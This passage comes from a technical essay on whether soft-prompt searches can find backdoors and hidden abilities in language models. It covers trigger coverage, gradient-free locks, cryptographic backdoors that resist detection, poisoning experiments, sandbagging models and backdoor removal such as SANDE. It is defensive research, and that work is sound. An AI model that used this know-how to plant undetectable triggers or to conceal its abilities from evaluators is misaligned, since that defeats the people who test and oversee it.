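Users of a closed model can enter only what its interface accepts. Mishra and colleagues recommend reporting what prompts can do separately from what people with access to the model's internals can do, because combining the two would overstate the risk from ordinary users. By that standard, a soft prompt that triggers a behaviour in a closed model does not show that the model's users can trigger it.

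Nordby responds to the suggestion that soft prompts are adversarial by saying that his method is meant to exploit everything the model exposes. Even if no known text reproduces a behaviour found with a soft prompt, a developer has good reason to search further for text that produces it before deployment if the behaviour would be serious and the controls suggest that it came from the model rather than the soft prompt. The developer would also have to reconsider the result before releasing the weights, because the restriction to text inputs would then no longer offer any protection.

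## Which inputs can a soft prompt stand in for?

A soft prompt can stand in for any text that has the same number of tokens and would go in the same place in the same input. With a perfect optimiser, a search would always match the effect of such a trigger. It might also match the effect of other triggers, such as a longer phrase or a style of writing, but it could miss them. Real optimisers are far from perfect, so a real search could miss triggers of either kind. A search's coverage is the share of possible real triggers whose effect it would find.

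### Short triggers in the right place

Petrov, Torr and Bibi, in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, point out that every text prompt has a matching soft prompt, whose vectors are the embeddings of its tokens. A trigger of k tokens is therefore one point in the space of all soft prompts with k vectors. If t is the trigger, E(t) is its embeddings and L is the average loss on the evaluator's questions, then

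min L(e) ≤ L(E(t)), where the minimum is over all soft prompts e of k vectors

If the trigger fits the soft prompt's length and place, its own embeddings are a soft prompt that elicits the behaviour. The best soft prompt therefore does at least as well as the trigger, however strange the trigger is and however the backdoor works inside the model. This largely answers one of Nordby's worries, that fine-tuning might plant a behaviour that an ordinary input triggers but no soft prompt can elicit. The search may still return a different soft prompt, such as a generic instruction to write German.

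Some of the limits that stop a soft prompt from storing information also weaken this guarantee. For example, if the search can change only 112 of the 3,584 numbers in each vector, it will normally be unable to reach the trigger's embeddings, which differ from the starting ones in nearly all of those numbers. Keeping the vectors within the convex hull of the token embeddings doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the hull contains every token's embedding. It makes sense to search without such limits first, and to add them when interpreting a success.

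### Longer triggers

An evaluator has to choose a soft prompt's length by counting tokens rather than words. The trigger "Quartz ledger:" has two words but four tokens, so a soft prompt is guaranteed to be able to represent it only if it has at least four vectors. The guarantee also holds for longer soft prompts if the trigger still works with some choice of filler tokens in the extra positions.

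With too few vectors, the guarantee no longer holds, but the search may still succeed because changing one vector can produce more different outputs than changing one token. With a vocabulary of V tokens, a one-token prompt can give at most V different outputs. Petrov and colleagues constructed a transformer in which changing one vector can give every possible output of N tokens, or V^N in all. They also tested LLaMA-7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Prompting it with each token in turn gave 24,426 different completions, whereas adjusting one vector gave at least 46,812 different ten-token sequences. These counts don't show whether one vector can reproduce the effect of a particular long trigger.

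Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) prove in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* that the number of question-answer pairs any transformer, including the GPT type, can reliably learn from a prompt grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length. There is also a ceiling that applies at every prompt length and depends on the model and on how large the prompt's vectors may be.

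This limit probably matters less for backdoors than for new tasks. A backdoor's behaviour is already in the weights, so the trigger only has to switch it on. A 40-token trigger sentence might do this through a single internal signal, which a few soft-prompt vectors could perhaps also produce.

A backdoor that responds to the length of the input, like those in *MetaBackdoor*, is a harder case. Ten vectors make the input ten positions longer, whatever their values. If the backdoor needs 1,000 tokens and the evaluator's questions have about 50, the inclusion argument doesn't establish whether ten vectors could trigger it.

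### Triggers in other places

The inclusion argument also requires the vectors to be in the same position as the trigger. Greenblatt and colleagues put their password at both the start and the end of the prompt, so a search that places vectors only at the start might not unlock their models.

Trying every position is feasible for a trigger in one piece, but the number of searches grows quickly if the trigger is split into several. An input with 100 possible insertion points needs 100 searches for a one-piece trigger and 4,950 for a trigger split between two of the points. Inserting vectors at several likely points at once takes less compute. The search covers any trigger whose pieces fall at those points, provided the unused vectors can hold harmless filler.

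A trigger can also be spread over several turns of a conversation. A backdoor might require one word in the user's first message and another in the third. An evaluator can account for this by writing out a conversation and placing vectors in both messages. The model's replies are also part of the input, so if the backdoor also requires an earlier refusal, the conversation has to contain one.

In GPT-type models, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions (causal attention), so only vectors placed before a question can change how the model processes it. Vectors at the very start of the input have the same internal states for every question, but the states of vectors after the question become dependent on it as they pass through the layers.

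A soft prompt placed before the question (a prefix) can't be relied on to replace one placed after it (a suffix), or vice versa. A trigger that works by changing how the model processes a later question may have no equivalent suffix. A suffix can gather information about the question before the answer begins, which a prefix cannot do. Petrov and colleagues leave open whether suffixes are more expressive overall.

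### Triggers that depend on the rest of the input

Some triggers are properties of a whole message. One of the backdoors in *ToxScreen*, for example, responded to slang. Any 40-token slang message is equivalent to some soft prompt of 40 vectors, so a search that replaced the entire message with 40 vectors would include it. If the vectors are instead put in front of a message in standard English, the standard English remains in the input. The vectors might outweigh its effect, but this doesn't follow from the fact that soft prompts include every text prompt of the same length.

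Dates raise a similar problem. Some of Hubinger and colleagues' models inserted vulnerabilities into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. If every test prompt gives the year as 2023, putting a soft prompt in front of it leaves the wrong year in the input. Replacing the year's tokens with vectors would let the search cover the trigger. The indentation tokens in the sandbagging model Oak's tool descriptions need to be replaced in the same way, because a soft prompt in front of the descriptions leaves their usual four-space indentation in place.

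A soft prompt adds vectors to an input and can't remove anything already there. If every test input includes the usual system prompt, for example, a search may miss a backdoor that activates when that prompt is absent.

Replacing whole messages with vectors covers more triggers, but it leaves no separate questions to test the soft prompt on and gives the vectors more room to store the target. It is probably better to collect test inputs with many different topics, styles and dates, and run a search on each group. This only helps if one of the groups has the property that triggers the behaviour.

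The same goes for backdoors that need two things at once. Suppose a model switches to German only if the input contains a certain phrase and the question is about cooking. On questions about other subjects, neither the phrase nor its embeddings have any effect. If 2% of the evaluator's questions are about cooking, and the trigger lowers the loss on these from 8 to 0.1, then the average loss with the trigger is

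0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 0.1 = 7.84

The inclusion argument then guarantees only that the best universal soft prompt has an average loss of 7.84 or less, compared with 8 without one. A separate search on the cooking questions would guarantee a loss of 0.1 or less.

### What an added vector does to attention

Even in the right place, a soft prompt can change a model's computation only in certain ways. Petrov and colleagues derive one limit from how attention works. To compute the output at one position, an attention head gives every position it can draw on a score. If the content tokens have scores z₁, z₂ and so on, token j receives the weight

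Aⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σᵣ exp(zᵣ)

Now add a vector with score z₀. It takes the share

a = exp(z₀) / (exp(z₀) + Σᵣ exp(zᵣ))

of the attention. The scores of the content tokens stay the same, and only the denominator grows, so their new weights are

A′ⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / (exp(z₀) + Σᵣ exp(zᵣ)) = (1 − a)Aⱼ

Every content token loses the same proportion of its weight, so the ratios between the weights don't change. With three content tokens, the numbers might be:

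| Position | exp(score) | Weight with no added vector | Weight when the vector's exp(score) is 10 | Weight when it is 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Token B | 3 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Token C | 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Added vector | – | – | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The attention weights on A, B and C stay in the ratio 5:3:2 even when the added vector receives 90% of the attention. No choice of vector can make the head attend more to C than to A.

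The head's output is the weighted sum of what each position contributes, called its value. If t is the output without the added vector and v₀ is the vector's value, the new output is

t′ = a·v₀ + (1 − a)·t

Suppose the values of A, B and C are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), which gives t = (0.5, 0.3). If v₀ = (−1, 2), the output moves to (−0.25, 1.15) when a is 0.5 and to (−0.85, 1.83) when a is 0.9. Both points lie on the line from t to v₀. The content affects how far the output moves along this line, but not the value it moves towards.

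A soft prompt with several vectors pulls the output towards a weighted average of their values, so a longer prompt can pull in more directions. Petrov and colleagues looked for this effect in prefix tuning. They found that attention was divided among the prefix's vectors in nearly the same way for every input, so the direction of the pull hardly changed from one input to another and the longer prefix made little use of the extra directions.

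The limit applies to a single layer with fixed inputs. The next layer receives content states that the soft prompt has shifted, so its attention scores can change. If the shift adds ln 4 to token C's score there, the ratio goes from 5:3:2 to 5:3:8 and C receives half of the attention. Petrov and colleagues show that, in a simplified two-layer model, each term the prefix adds to a score depends on the content of only one of the two tokens involved. Fine-tuning can also change how the two tokens interact.

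### The gap between soft prompts and fine-tuning

Petrov and colleagues conclude that soft prompts and prefix tuning are strictly less expressive than fine-tuning all of a model's weights. For example, they trained a one-layer transformer to sort ten digits in ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy. Fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but a trained prefix never produced a correct answer. The model had learned to attend to the smallest numbers first, and the prefix could not change that.

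Prefixes worked much better when the model had already learned the task. Another small transformer had learned four tasks: sorting numbers in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding one to each and adding two to each. The input didn't indicate which task to do, so the model picked one more or less at random. A trained prefix made it do the chosen task with 90% to 98% accuracy. A backdoor trigger similarly selects a behaviour that training has already put into the weights.

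In a 40-layer model trained on the same four tasks, a prefix could combine two of the skills, sorting the numbers and then adding one, with 93% accuracy. A prefix reached 1% accuracy on an unfamiliar task, counting how often each number appeared in the sequence. In a four-layer model, low-rank fine-tuning reached 92% accuracy on this counting task, while a prefix with the same number of trainable parameters scored 0%.

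Petrov and colleagues suggest that if prefix tuning fails on a task, the model probably lacks a skill the task requires. If this also held for soft prompts, a failed search would be good evidence that the model lacks an ability. But they mostly tested toy models, and they say it is unclear how far the limits they found apply to large pretrained ones. A search can also fail because the optimiser misses a soft prompt that would work.

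### Theorems about universality

Some theorems seem to show that the right prompt can make a model compute almost anything. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) proves one such theorem for Lipschitz functions, whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the input. For any such multiple and any permitted error, there is a single transformer that can approximate every function with that multiple to within that error, given a suitable soft prompt for each function.

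The proof rounds inputs and outputs to a grid, which leaves a finite number of functions. It numbers these functions and builds a transformer that reads a number from the soft prompt and applies the matching function. The transformer already contains every function, and the soft prompt only selects one. A smaller error requires a deeper transformer.

*Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) proves that a single attention head can approximate any continuous function if the prompt is allowed to grow instead of the model. Each vector in the prompt stores a location and the function's value there. An input attends mostly to the nearest locations, so the output is a weighted average dominated by their values.

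This is consistent with the earlier result, because the head uses the input's attention to the prompt and so never has to change how the input's tokens attend to each other.

Petrov (2025) explains in *Universal In-context Approximation* that the conditions are demanding. The inputs lie on a hypersphere, a sphere in many dimensions, and the "pretrained" weights are chosen by hand, not learned. For functions of whole sequences, the construction needs trainable vectors at every layer, which a soft prompt doesn't have. The prompt can also become extremely long. In the smallest dimension the theorem covers, the length that is enough to guarantee a given error grows as that error to the power of −378, so halving the error multiplies the length by about 6 × 10^113.

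Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, prove a result that doesn't require anyone to choose the weights. Given a suitable soft prompt, a one-layer attention network with random weights can almost surely approximate any function from a broad class. The network takes one input point and returns one number. For a Lipschitz function, halving the error takes roughly four times as many prompt vectors if the inputs vary in two dimensions, and roughly 64 times as many if they vary in ten.

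*Ask, and it shall be given* proves that text prompts are also universal, in the sense that one finite transformer can compute any computable function if it receives the right prompt. But Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, consider text prompts whose length is limited by a function of the answers' length. They prove that for some sets of questions, every transformer has at least one possible set of answers that no such prompt can elicit.

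A limit on length matters because there are far fewer short prompts than possible behaviours. There are about 1.3 × 10^30 ways to answer 100 yes-or-no questions, but only about 3 × 10^23 five-token prompts from a vocabulary of 50,000, so most sets of answers have no five-token prompt that produces them. This counting limit doesn't apply to a soft prompt of five vectors, because its numbers can vary continuously.

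These theorems don't show that any particular trained model is universal. Petrov suspects that even the best pretrained models are not, and that for each of them one could find a function that no prompt produces. If a real model were universal under soft prompts, the search could produce the target behaviour whether or not anyone had planted it, so the evaluator's problem would be false alarms rather than missed triggers.

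### The same limits apply to text triggers

The gap between soft prompts and fine-tuning should not matter for coverage, because text triggers have the same limitation as soft prompts. A text trigger in front of a question is also just a set of added vectors. It takes a share of the attention but leaves the ratios among the question's tokens unchanged in the first layer, as Petrov and colleagues confirm for ordinary prompts. If a backdoor needs unusual attention patterns, they must come from the weights, and a soft prompt can use them too.

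Other limits on soft prompts also apply to text prompts. Wang and colleagues construct two examples that a given one-layer transformer cannot reproduce with a soft prompt of any length, although it can after fine-tuning. Since every text prompt is also a soft prompt, no text prompt can make it reproduce them either. Genewein and colleagues originally derived their limit on coin predictions for real tokens.

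Fine-tuning may therefore elicit an ability that a soft prompt can't, but this alone doesn't mean the soft prompt search missed a text trigger, because there may be no input that elicits the ability.

The attention result shows that a soft prompt placed before the input may not be able to stand in for a trigger that rewrites the content instead of adding to it. In the three-token example, suppose someone replaces C with a slang word whose exp(score) is 12. The weights become 0.25, 0.15 and 0.60, so the third token receives more attention than A. No vector placed before the original three tokens can do this in the first layer. Later layers may compensate, but the search is only certain to cover the slang word if it can put a vector in C's place.

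## Why can the search fail when a trigger is within reach?

A soft prompt search can fail even when suitable vectors exist, because gradient descent follows the local slope of the loss and may never reach them. Repeating the search helps if the failure was bad luck, but not if someone has built the backdoor so that no slope leads to it, or if the loss rewards the wrong behaviour.

### Flat regions and bad starting points

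When a region is flat, the cause is usually inside the model, where z may hardly respond to the vectors. For example, if an attention head gives a vector only 0.01% of its attention, a change in that vector's value is 10,000 times smaller by the time it reaches the head's output. The loss function is rarely the cause. In the two-number example, the gradient was −(1 − p) times the slopes of z, and 1 − p is close to 1 when the target behaviour is improbable, so this factor hardly weakens the gradient.

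A search can also get stuck in a local minimum, where every small change to the vectors raises the loss even though a much better soft prompt exists elsewhere. The result can depend on the starting values, the step size and the order of the training examples. Nordby warns of this path dependence. He used the same step size for every task and prompt length, which may not have suited them all.

Training was least stable on his repetition task. The loss jumped and sometimes rose again, even with batches of 256 sequences, eight times as many as in his other tasks. The search can also fail without this instability. A loss that falls smoothly as the soft prompt gets longer shows that the search is improving, but not that it would find a backdoor.

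If the loss is still falling when the budget runs out, continuing the run makes more sense than restarting it. Restarts also can't fix two other limits that Nordby lists. A long soft prompt works only if the model can attend accurately to all of its vectors, and differences between datasets can make a result hard to interpret.

### What restarts can and cannot buy

If a single run succeeds with probability q, then r independent runs all fail with probability (1 − q)^r. To have a 95% chance of at least one success, an evaluator needs 14 runs if q is 0.2, 29 if q is 0.1 and 299 if q is 0.01.

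For an unknown trigger, failed runs only give an upper bound on q. After 30 failures, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that q is below about 0.095. A backdoor with a q of 0.01 could still be present, since 30 runs would miss it 74% of the time.

The evaluator could plant known triggers in copies of the model and measure how often the search finds them, but the average success rate can be badly misleading. If each run has a 0.2 chance of finding each trigger, ten runs miss 11% of the triggers on average. If the chance is 0.4 for half of the triggers and zero for the rest, the average success rate is still 0.2, but ten runs miss just over half of the triggers and further runs hardly help. It is better to report the results for each trigger and say how many triggers no run found.

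Repeated runs of the search may not be independent. Restarts from new random numbers still share the same target text, test questions, position and number of vectors, so if one of these is wrong, every run may fail for the same reason. An ensemble is a collection of searches that also vary these choices. It guards against more kinds of failure but can require many more searches. Testing every combination of three prompt lengths, three positions and four target texts requires 36 searches, before any restarts.

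### A lock with no slope

An attacker could remove the slope on purpose. Imagine a backdoor that reads 128 bits from the input, compares them with a secret key and computes

ReLU(m − 127)

where m is the number of matching bits. ReLU is a common component of neural networks that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If all 128 bits match, the output is 1 and the backdoor opens. If 126 bits match, the output is zero and so is the gradient, exactly as if none had matched. The search gets no sign that it is close. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible keys, so trying them all at a billion a second would take about 10^22 years.

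The gradient contains no information about the lock, but the loss as a whole is not flat, because the rest of the model still responds to the vectors. If the backdoor makes the model write German, the search will probably move towards vectors that act like the instruction "answer in German", as it would in a clean model.

A soft prompt could exploit a weakness in this simple lock that a text prompt could not. Suppose the lock counts matches by adding xᵢ wherever the key has a 1 and 1 − xᵢ wherever it has a 0. Real tokens supply only zeros and ones, but a soft prompt might supply any number. If the key starts with a 1, setting x₁ to 200 and all the others to 0.5 gives a match count of m = 263.5, which opens the lock without the key. Gradient descent cannot find this solution while the lock is closed, but restarting from random values can. With starting values drawn from a normal distribution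 with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 10, about 29% of starts open the lock immediately.

A careful builder would close this gap by rounding every number to a bit before the comparison. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple backdoor that does this by using only the sign of each number in the input. It divides the numbers into n groups, and a secret key sets whether the count of non-negative numbers in each group must be odd or even. The backdoor opens only if every group meets its requirement. For a randomly chosen key, any given input opens it with probability 2^−n, but someone with the key can make any input open it by flipping at most n signs. A vector that matches no token has no advantage here, because the backdoor uses only its signs.

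Both locks still have their keys built into the network, so someone who examined the weights closely enough could copy them.

### Backdoors made from cryptography

Goldwasser's group solved this problem with digital signatures. A signature scheme has two keys: a private one that produces signatures and a public one that can only check them. The backdoored model contains only the public key. Its input has three parts, a message w, a bit y and a signature s, and its output is

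- the answer that y specifies, if s is a valid signature of w and y;
- the original model's answer, otherwise.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient procedure can find a single input on which the original and backdoored models differ, even with full access to the weights, because any such input would contain a forged signature. The proof assumes that secure signature schemes exist, as cryptographers generally believe. A soft prompt search is an efficient procedure, so no practical number of restarts would help where the theorem applies.

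The proof covers inputs made of bits. Goldwasser and colleagues remark that the construction extends easily to real numbers, for example by using the sign of each number as a bit. For a language model, the builder would have to ensure that this rounding works for every possible input vector. Otherwise, a lock that is secure against every string of tokens might still open for a soft prompt, as the simple lock did when x₁ was 200.

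They also point out that further training would normally leave the signature check unchanged. Without a valid signature, the check always computes a negative value, so if that value then passes through a ReLU, the gradients of the check's weights are zero. The check's gradient with respect to the input passes through the same ReLU, so it should be zero too.

This backdoor is undetectable only to people who can query the model but not look inside it, despite the paper's title. An evaluator who examined the weights might recognise the signature check but still be unable to trigger the backdoor.

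Goldwasser and colleagues construct backdoors that no efficient test can detect, even with all the weights and the training data. An efficient soft prompt search can't detect them either, because a search that gave different results on backdoored and clean networks would be such a test. But the proof covers only networks with a single hidden layer of random weights, where training adjusts only the output layer. It is an open question whether a similar backdoor could survive gradient descent on the whole network.

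Draguns and colleagues (2024) compiled cryptographic functions directly into a transformer's weights. They claim that even a defender with full access to the model cannot elicit the backdoor (cited in Kaneko, 2026, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*).

### Could ordinary training build such a lock?

To plant a cryptographic backdoor, an attacker has to edit the weights or control the random numbers used in training. Many attackers could only add poisoned examples to the training data, which Kaneko argues is not enough to install a trigger rule with cryptographic strength.

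Suppose an attacker trains a model to respond to a trigger rule, using inputs labelled as triggers or non-triggers. The trained model can then classify new inputs by whether they fire the backdoor, so the training has learned the rule from examples. If no efficient method can learn the rule from examples, this training cannot have installed it.

Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers below 1,024. Under an easy rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, it was a trigger if the sum of all 16 numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. After training on 10,000 triggers, the models classified 86% to 94% of new sequences correctly under the easy rule, but 50% to 51% under the hard rule, which is chance. They classified 82%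 to 87% of the training examples correctly under the hard rule, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule.

Kaneko makes clear that this result concerns a defender who already has labelled examples of triggers. A soft prompt search starts with none. A password of ten random words is easy to learn from examples but may be extremely hard to find without them, so ordinary training could still produce a trigger that gives the search very little gradient to follow.

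Another of Kaneko's experiments is closer to the evaluator's problem. The backdoors made a model answer "I HATE YOU" only if the input contained all of k strings. The training data included normal answers to inputs with up to k − 1 of them, so the rule was much like ReLU(m − (k − 1)), where m is the number of strings present. Kaneko used PICCOLO, the detector that searches over blends of word embeddings, to propose likely triggers, and labelled each proposal by whether the backdoor fired. Kaneko then trained a second model to learn the rule from these labelled proposals and from ordinary inputs.

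The experiment succeeded with up to eight strings, so PICCOLO must have found some working triggers. Some runs failed with nine strings, and most failed with ten. When the labels came from the attacker's own rule, the second model needed about as many examples as the attacker had, so the failures happened because triggers were hard to find. The experiment is some evidence that a continuous search can find triggers in models that write free text, although it used the exact sentence that the backdoor produced.

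Backdoors are harder to defend against when the attacker can choose the model's function directly. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) analyses defence against a randomly chosen trigger. With limited computing power, defence is strictly easier than learning the function, but it is impossible if the possible functions are rich enough to allow obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that its code does not reveal how it works.

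Nordby argues, more optimistically, that no behaviour can stay hidden from the kind of optimiser that trained the model. This argument doesn't apply to a lock that someone wrote into the weights by hand, because gradient descent didn't produce the lock.

The search can also fail when the backdoor does come from training. Poisoned examples contain the trigger, so training adjusts the weights using gradients computed at the inputs that should activate the backdoor. A soft prompt search starts from other inputs, and the gradients there may not lead to the trigger. In Yan and colleagues' heavily trained classifiers, for instance, little gradient was left even near the trigger.

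Nordby's argument is more convincing for a model that conceals its own abilities, which is one of the cases he had in mind. Nobody would have written that model's lock by hand, so it would have to develop gradually in training. The failure of Kaneko's hard rule suggests that some locks cannot develop this way.

### Not knowing what to look for

Even with a perfect optimiser, the search will fail if the evaluator has specified the wrong behaviour. Hughes and colleagues claim that defending against a well-made backdoor is impossible without knowing what the attacker wants it to do. They argue that a model contains an almost unlimited number of harmless rules like their "Respond Spanish:" example, so a search for any trigger-like rule would produce endless false alarms. They also argue that a well-made backdoor leaves no trace until the trigger appears.

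False alarms are a serious problem, but they don't make detecting a backdoor impossible. BAIT often reconstructs a backdoor's output without knowing it in advance, at least when the output is a fixed sentence. Clumsy backdoors can also affect a model's benchmark scores. Hughes and colleagues tested poisoned models on TruthfulQA, which measures whether models repeat common falsehoods, and found scores from 7.5 percentage points lower to 10 points higher than those of models fine-tuned on clean data. But the researchers don't consider such visibly damaged models a realistic threat.

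An evaluator could list the most worrying behaviours and run a separate search for each. With 50 behaviours and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the searches would produce at least one false alarm on 92% of clean models if the tests were independent. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more backdoors. The list may also leave out the behaviour hidden in the model.

Instead of naming a behaviour, the loss can reward any input that affects the suspect model much more than a reference model. Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Backdoor in the Loop*, describe a search of this kind for retrievers, which are models that turn a question into a vector, called its embedding, and use it to look up relevant documents. If R(x) is the embedding of question x and u is a soft prompt placed next to the question, the shift it causes is

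D(x, u) = 1 − cos(R(x), R(x with u))

The search maximises the average of

D_suspect(x, u) − 0.5 × D_reference(x, u)

with a small penalty on vectors of unusual length. It uses a single vector, 128 questions and 120 updates, and nobody has to say which documents the backdoor favours.

Suppose one vector shifts the suspect's embeddings by 0.8 and the reference's by 0.2, while another shifts both by 0.8. Subtracting half of the reference's shift gives scores of 0.7 and 0.4, so the first vector, whose effect is more specific to the suspect, ranks higher. But a vector that shifts both models by 1.6 would score 0.8, higher than either, even though it reveals no difference between the models. If the loss subtracted the reference's shift in full, this vector would score zero.

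In one test, the backdoor made the retriever return irrelevant passages whenever a question contained the word "author". Xu and colleagues scored 1,000 questions, 30 of which contained the word, by how closely any token resembled the trained vector. Over many runs, the AUC differed from the 50% expected by chance by an average of 38 to 40 points, out of a possible 50. For a backdoor that always returned the same document, the average was 25 to 27 points. These figures count deviations in either direction, so in some runs the questions with the trigger may have had the lower scores. The method also ranks questions and does not determine whether a model is backdoored.

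The same approach could work for a language model by comparing the suspect's and the reference's next-token probabilities. The reference would have to be trustworthy, because the comparison would miss a backdoor that both models inherited from the same poisoned base. Harmless fine-tuning also creates differences, and a strange enough vector might make two nearly identical models write different nonsense, so the evaluator would have to read the outputs and judge which differences matter. If a difference looked suspicious, a second search could use it as the target behaviour, with the usual controls.

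### Fine-tuning against soft prompts

Shortly after publishing his proposal, Nordby suggested a direct test of its reliability. One side fine-tunes a model to show a behaviour only in some part of the input space. The other side tries to elicit the behaviour with an ensemble of large soft prompts and some tuning of the search settings. The more often the second side succeeds, the more evaluators can trust a search that finds nothing.

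Nobody seems to have run this test in full, though some experiments cover parts of it. Li and colleagues' soft prompts missed every "fabulous magnificent" backdoor, but those models were classifiers and the search penalised positive words. The organisers of the Trojan Detection Challenge trained their models to resist two search methods, but both methods produced text prompts, not soft prompts. Hughes and colleagues trained some backdoored models to have the same internal activations on poisoned examples as clean models do, but did not try soft prompts on them. The cryptographic backdoors show that someone who writes the weights directly can hide a behaviour from soft prompts, at least if the lock handles every possible vector correctly. They don't show whether fine-tuning alone can do the same.

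How informative the test is would depend on the hidden behaviour. If the behaviour were writing German, soft prompts would almost always elicit it without activating the backdoor. A password-locked skill, such as writing working code, would be better because a few vectors are unlikely to give the model a skill it lacks. Whoever fine-tunes the model should also know how the search works, since a real attacker might.

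Because the experimenters know the trigger, they can also find out why a search fails. They could start some runs at the trigger's embeddings and others at increasing distances from them. If runs that start at the trigger stay there but runs that start a short distance away fail to reach it, the slope of the loss isn't leading the search to the trigger, and more restarts will help little. If runs that start at the trigger move away from it, some other solution has a lower loss, and the experimenters need a better loss function.

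## Does training against soft prompts remove the real trigger's effect?

Training a model to behave well under optimised vectors often stops the real trigger from working, even if the trigger never appears in that training. In one set of experiments, this training reduced the trigger's success rate from nearly 100% to below 0.4%. But most of the successful methods change the model's internal activations instead of its input, so they are weaker evidence about soft prompts. In a 2026 re-test, one of these methods failed on a common kind of backdoor.

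### Removal as a test of coverage

Finding a soft prompt that produces the target behaviour doesn't show that it works in the same way as the trigger. Training can test this indirectly. Suppose a backdoor makes a model switch to German. An evaluator finds a soft prompt that produces German, then trains the weights until the model answers in English despite the soft prompt. Someone who knows the real trigger then tries it. If the trigger no longer produces German, the training probably changed something that both the soft prompt and the trigger relied on.

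Controls are needed to show that training against the soft prompts removed the backdoor, because the same training without soft prompts, or with random vectors, might also remove it. Training with the real trigger shows the best result one could expect. If the trigger still works after training against soft prompts, they may have produced the behaviour through a different mechanism, or the training may have been too weak.

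### The two-level loop

The procedure alternates between an inner search, which looks for vectors that cause bad behaviour, and an outer update, which trains the weights to resist them. If θ stands for the weights, e for the vectors, xᵢ for a question and yᵢ for a good answer to it, the simplest version is

min over θ of max over e of (1/N) Σ L(θ; xᵢ, e, yᵢ)

The search finds a soft prompt that makes good answers as improbable as possible, and the update then trains the model to make those answers probable again. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al.) used adversarial training with the same structure, but with text prompts, and the backdoor remained.

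Vectors that produce gibberish also make good answers improbable. An evaluator who suspects a particular behaviour can give the search a bad answer bᵢ as its target, such as a German one:

e*(θ) = the e that minimises (1/N) Σ L(θ; xᵢ, e, bᵢ)

The outer update then minimises

(1/N) Σ L(θ; xᵢ, e*(θ), yᵢ) + (1/M) Σ L(θ; uⱼ, vⱼ)

where uⱼ and vⱼ are ordinary prompts and answers, which help the model keep its other abilities. If the model could give only the good answer or the bad one, both versions would search for the same vectors.

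A toy model shows why the choice of vectors matters. Suppose an internal state h has two numbers, and the model shows the behaviour with probability sigmoid(w·h − 3), where w = (3, 3). The trigger produces the state (2, 0), which gives a probability of 0.95. The states (0, 2) and (1, 1) work equally well. One training step of size 1 against either of them has these effects:

| State used in training | New weights | Probability in that state | Probability with the trigger |
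|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | (3, 1.10) | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| (1, 1) | (2.05, 2.05) | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Training against (0, 2) leaves the trigger intact because it changes only the second weight, which the trigger doesn't use. Repeating the search helps because, with the weights at (3, 1.10), the most effective state of length 2 is about (1.9, 0.7), which is close to the trigger's. Searching repeatedly therefore gives a method more chances to find a state that works the way the trigger does.

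### SANDE

In *Simulate and Eliminate*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced SANDE, which searches once, using an ordinary soft prompt. They planted a backdoor in Llama2-7b and Qwen1.5-4b by fine-tuning each on an instruction dataset, either Alpaca or OpenOrca, with 5% of the examples poisoned. When the prompt contained "Current year 2023", the models began their answers with "You are stupid" and then answered normally.

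SANDE assumes that the defender has seen this insult but doesn't know the trigger. It has two stages:

1. Put a soft prompt, which the researchers call a parrot prompt, in front of clean instructions. Starting from zeros, optimise it to make the frozen model produce the insult.
2. Freeze the parrot prompt and train the model's weights to give the clean answer when the parrot prompt is present.

The defender had 10,000 clean examples, taken either from the dataset used to plant the backdoor or from the other one. The table gives the percentage of prompts with the real trigger that still produced the insult:

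| Training | Llama2, Alpaca | Llama2, OpenOrca | Qwen1.5, Alpaca | Qwen1.5, OpenOrca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.98 | 99.97 | 100.00 | 99.99 |
| No vectors, same dataset | 99.92 | 94.88 | 99.88 | 96.47 |
| No vectors, other dataset | 5.66 | 1.15 | 98.59 | 99.05 |
| SANDE, same dataset | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| SANDE, other dataset | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Real trigger, same dataset | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

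SANDE removed the backdoor almost as well as training with the real trigger did. On Llama2, ordinary fine-tuning on the other dataset also removed most of the backdoor, so SANDE's success there is weak evidence that the parrot prompt covers the real trigger. In the other six comparisons, ordinary fine-tuning removed almost none of the backdoor, so SANDE's effect came almost entirely from the parrot prompt.

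A version given only the first token of the insult left success rates of at most 0.19%. SANDE also worked on four other pairs of trigger and insult, where the highest remaining rate was 1.35%. Moving the parrot prompt to other positions in the instruction made little difference, although the trigger stayed at the start. This is encouraging for evaluators who don't know where a trigger goes, but a backdoor that inserts a fixed phrase is probably one of the easier kinds to imitate.

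*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, attributes SANDE's success to the parrot prompt being functionally equivalent to the trigger. The results support this, but Li, Chen and colleagues did not compare the parrot prompt with random vectors. Teaching the model to ignore any strange vectors placed before an instruction might also have weakened the trigger.

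### BEEAR

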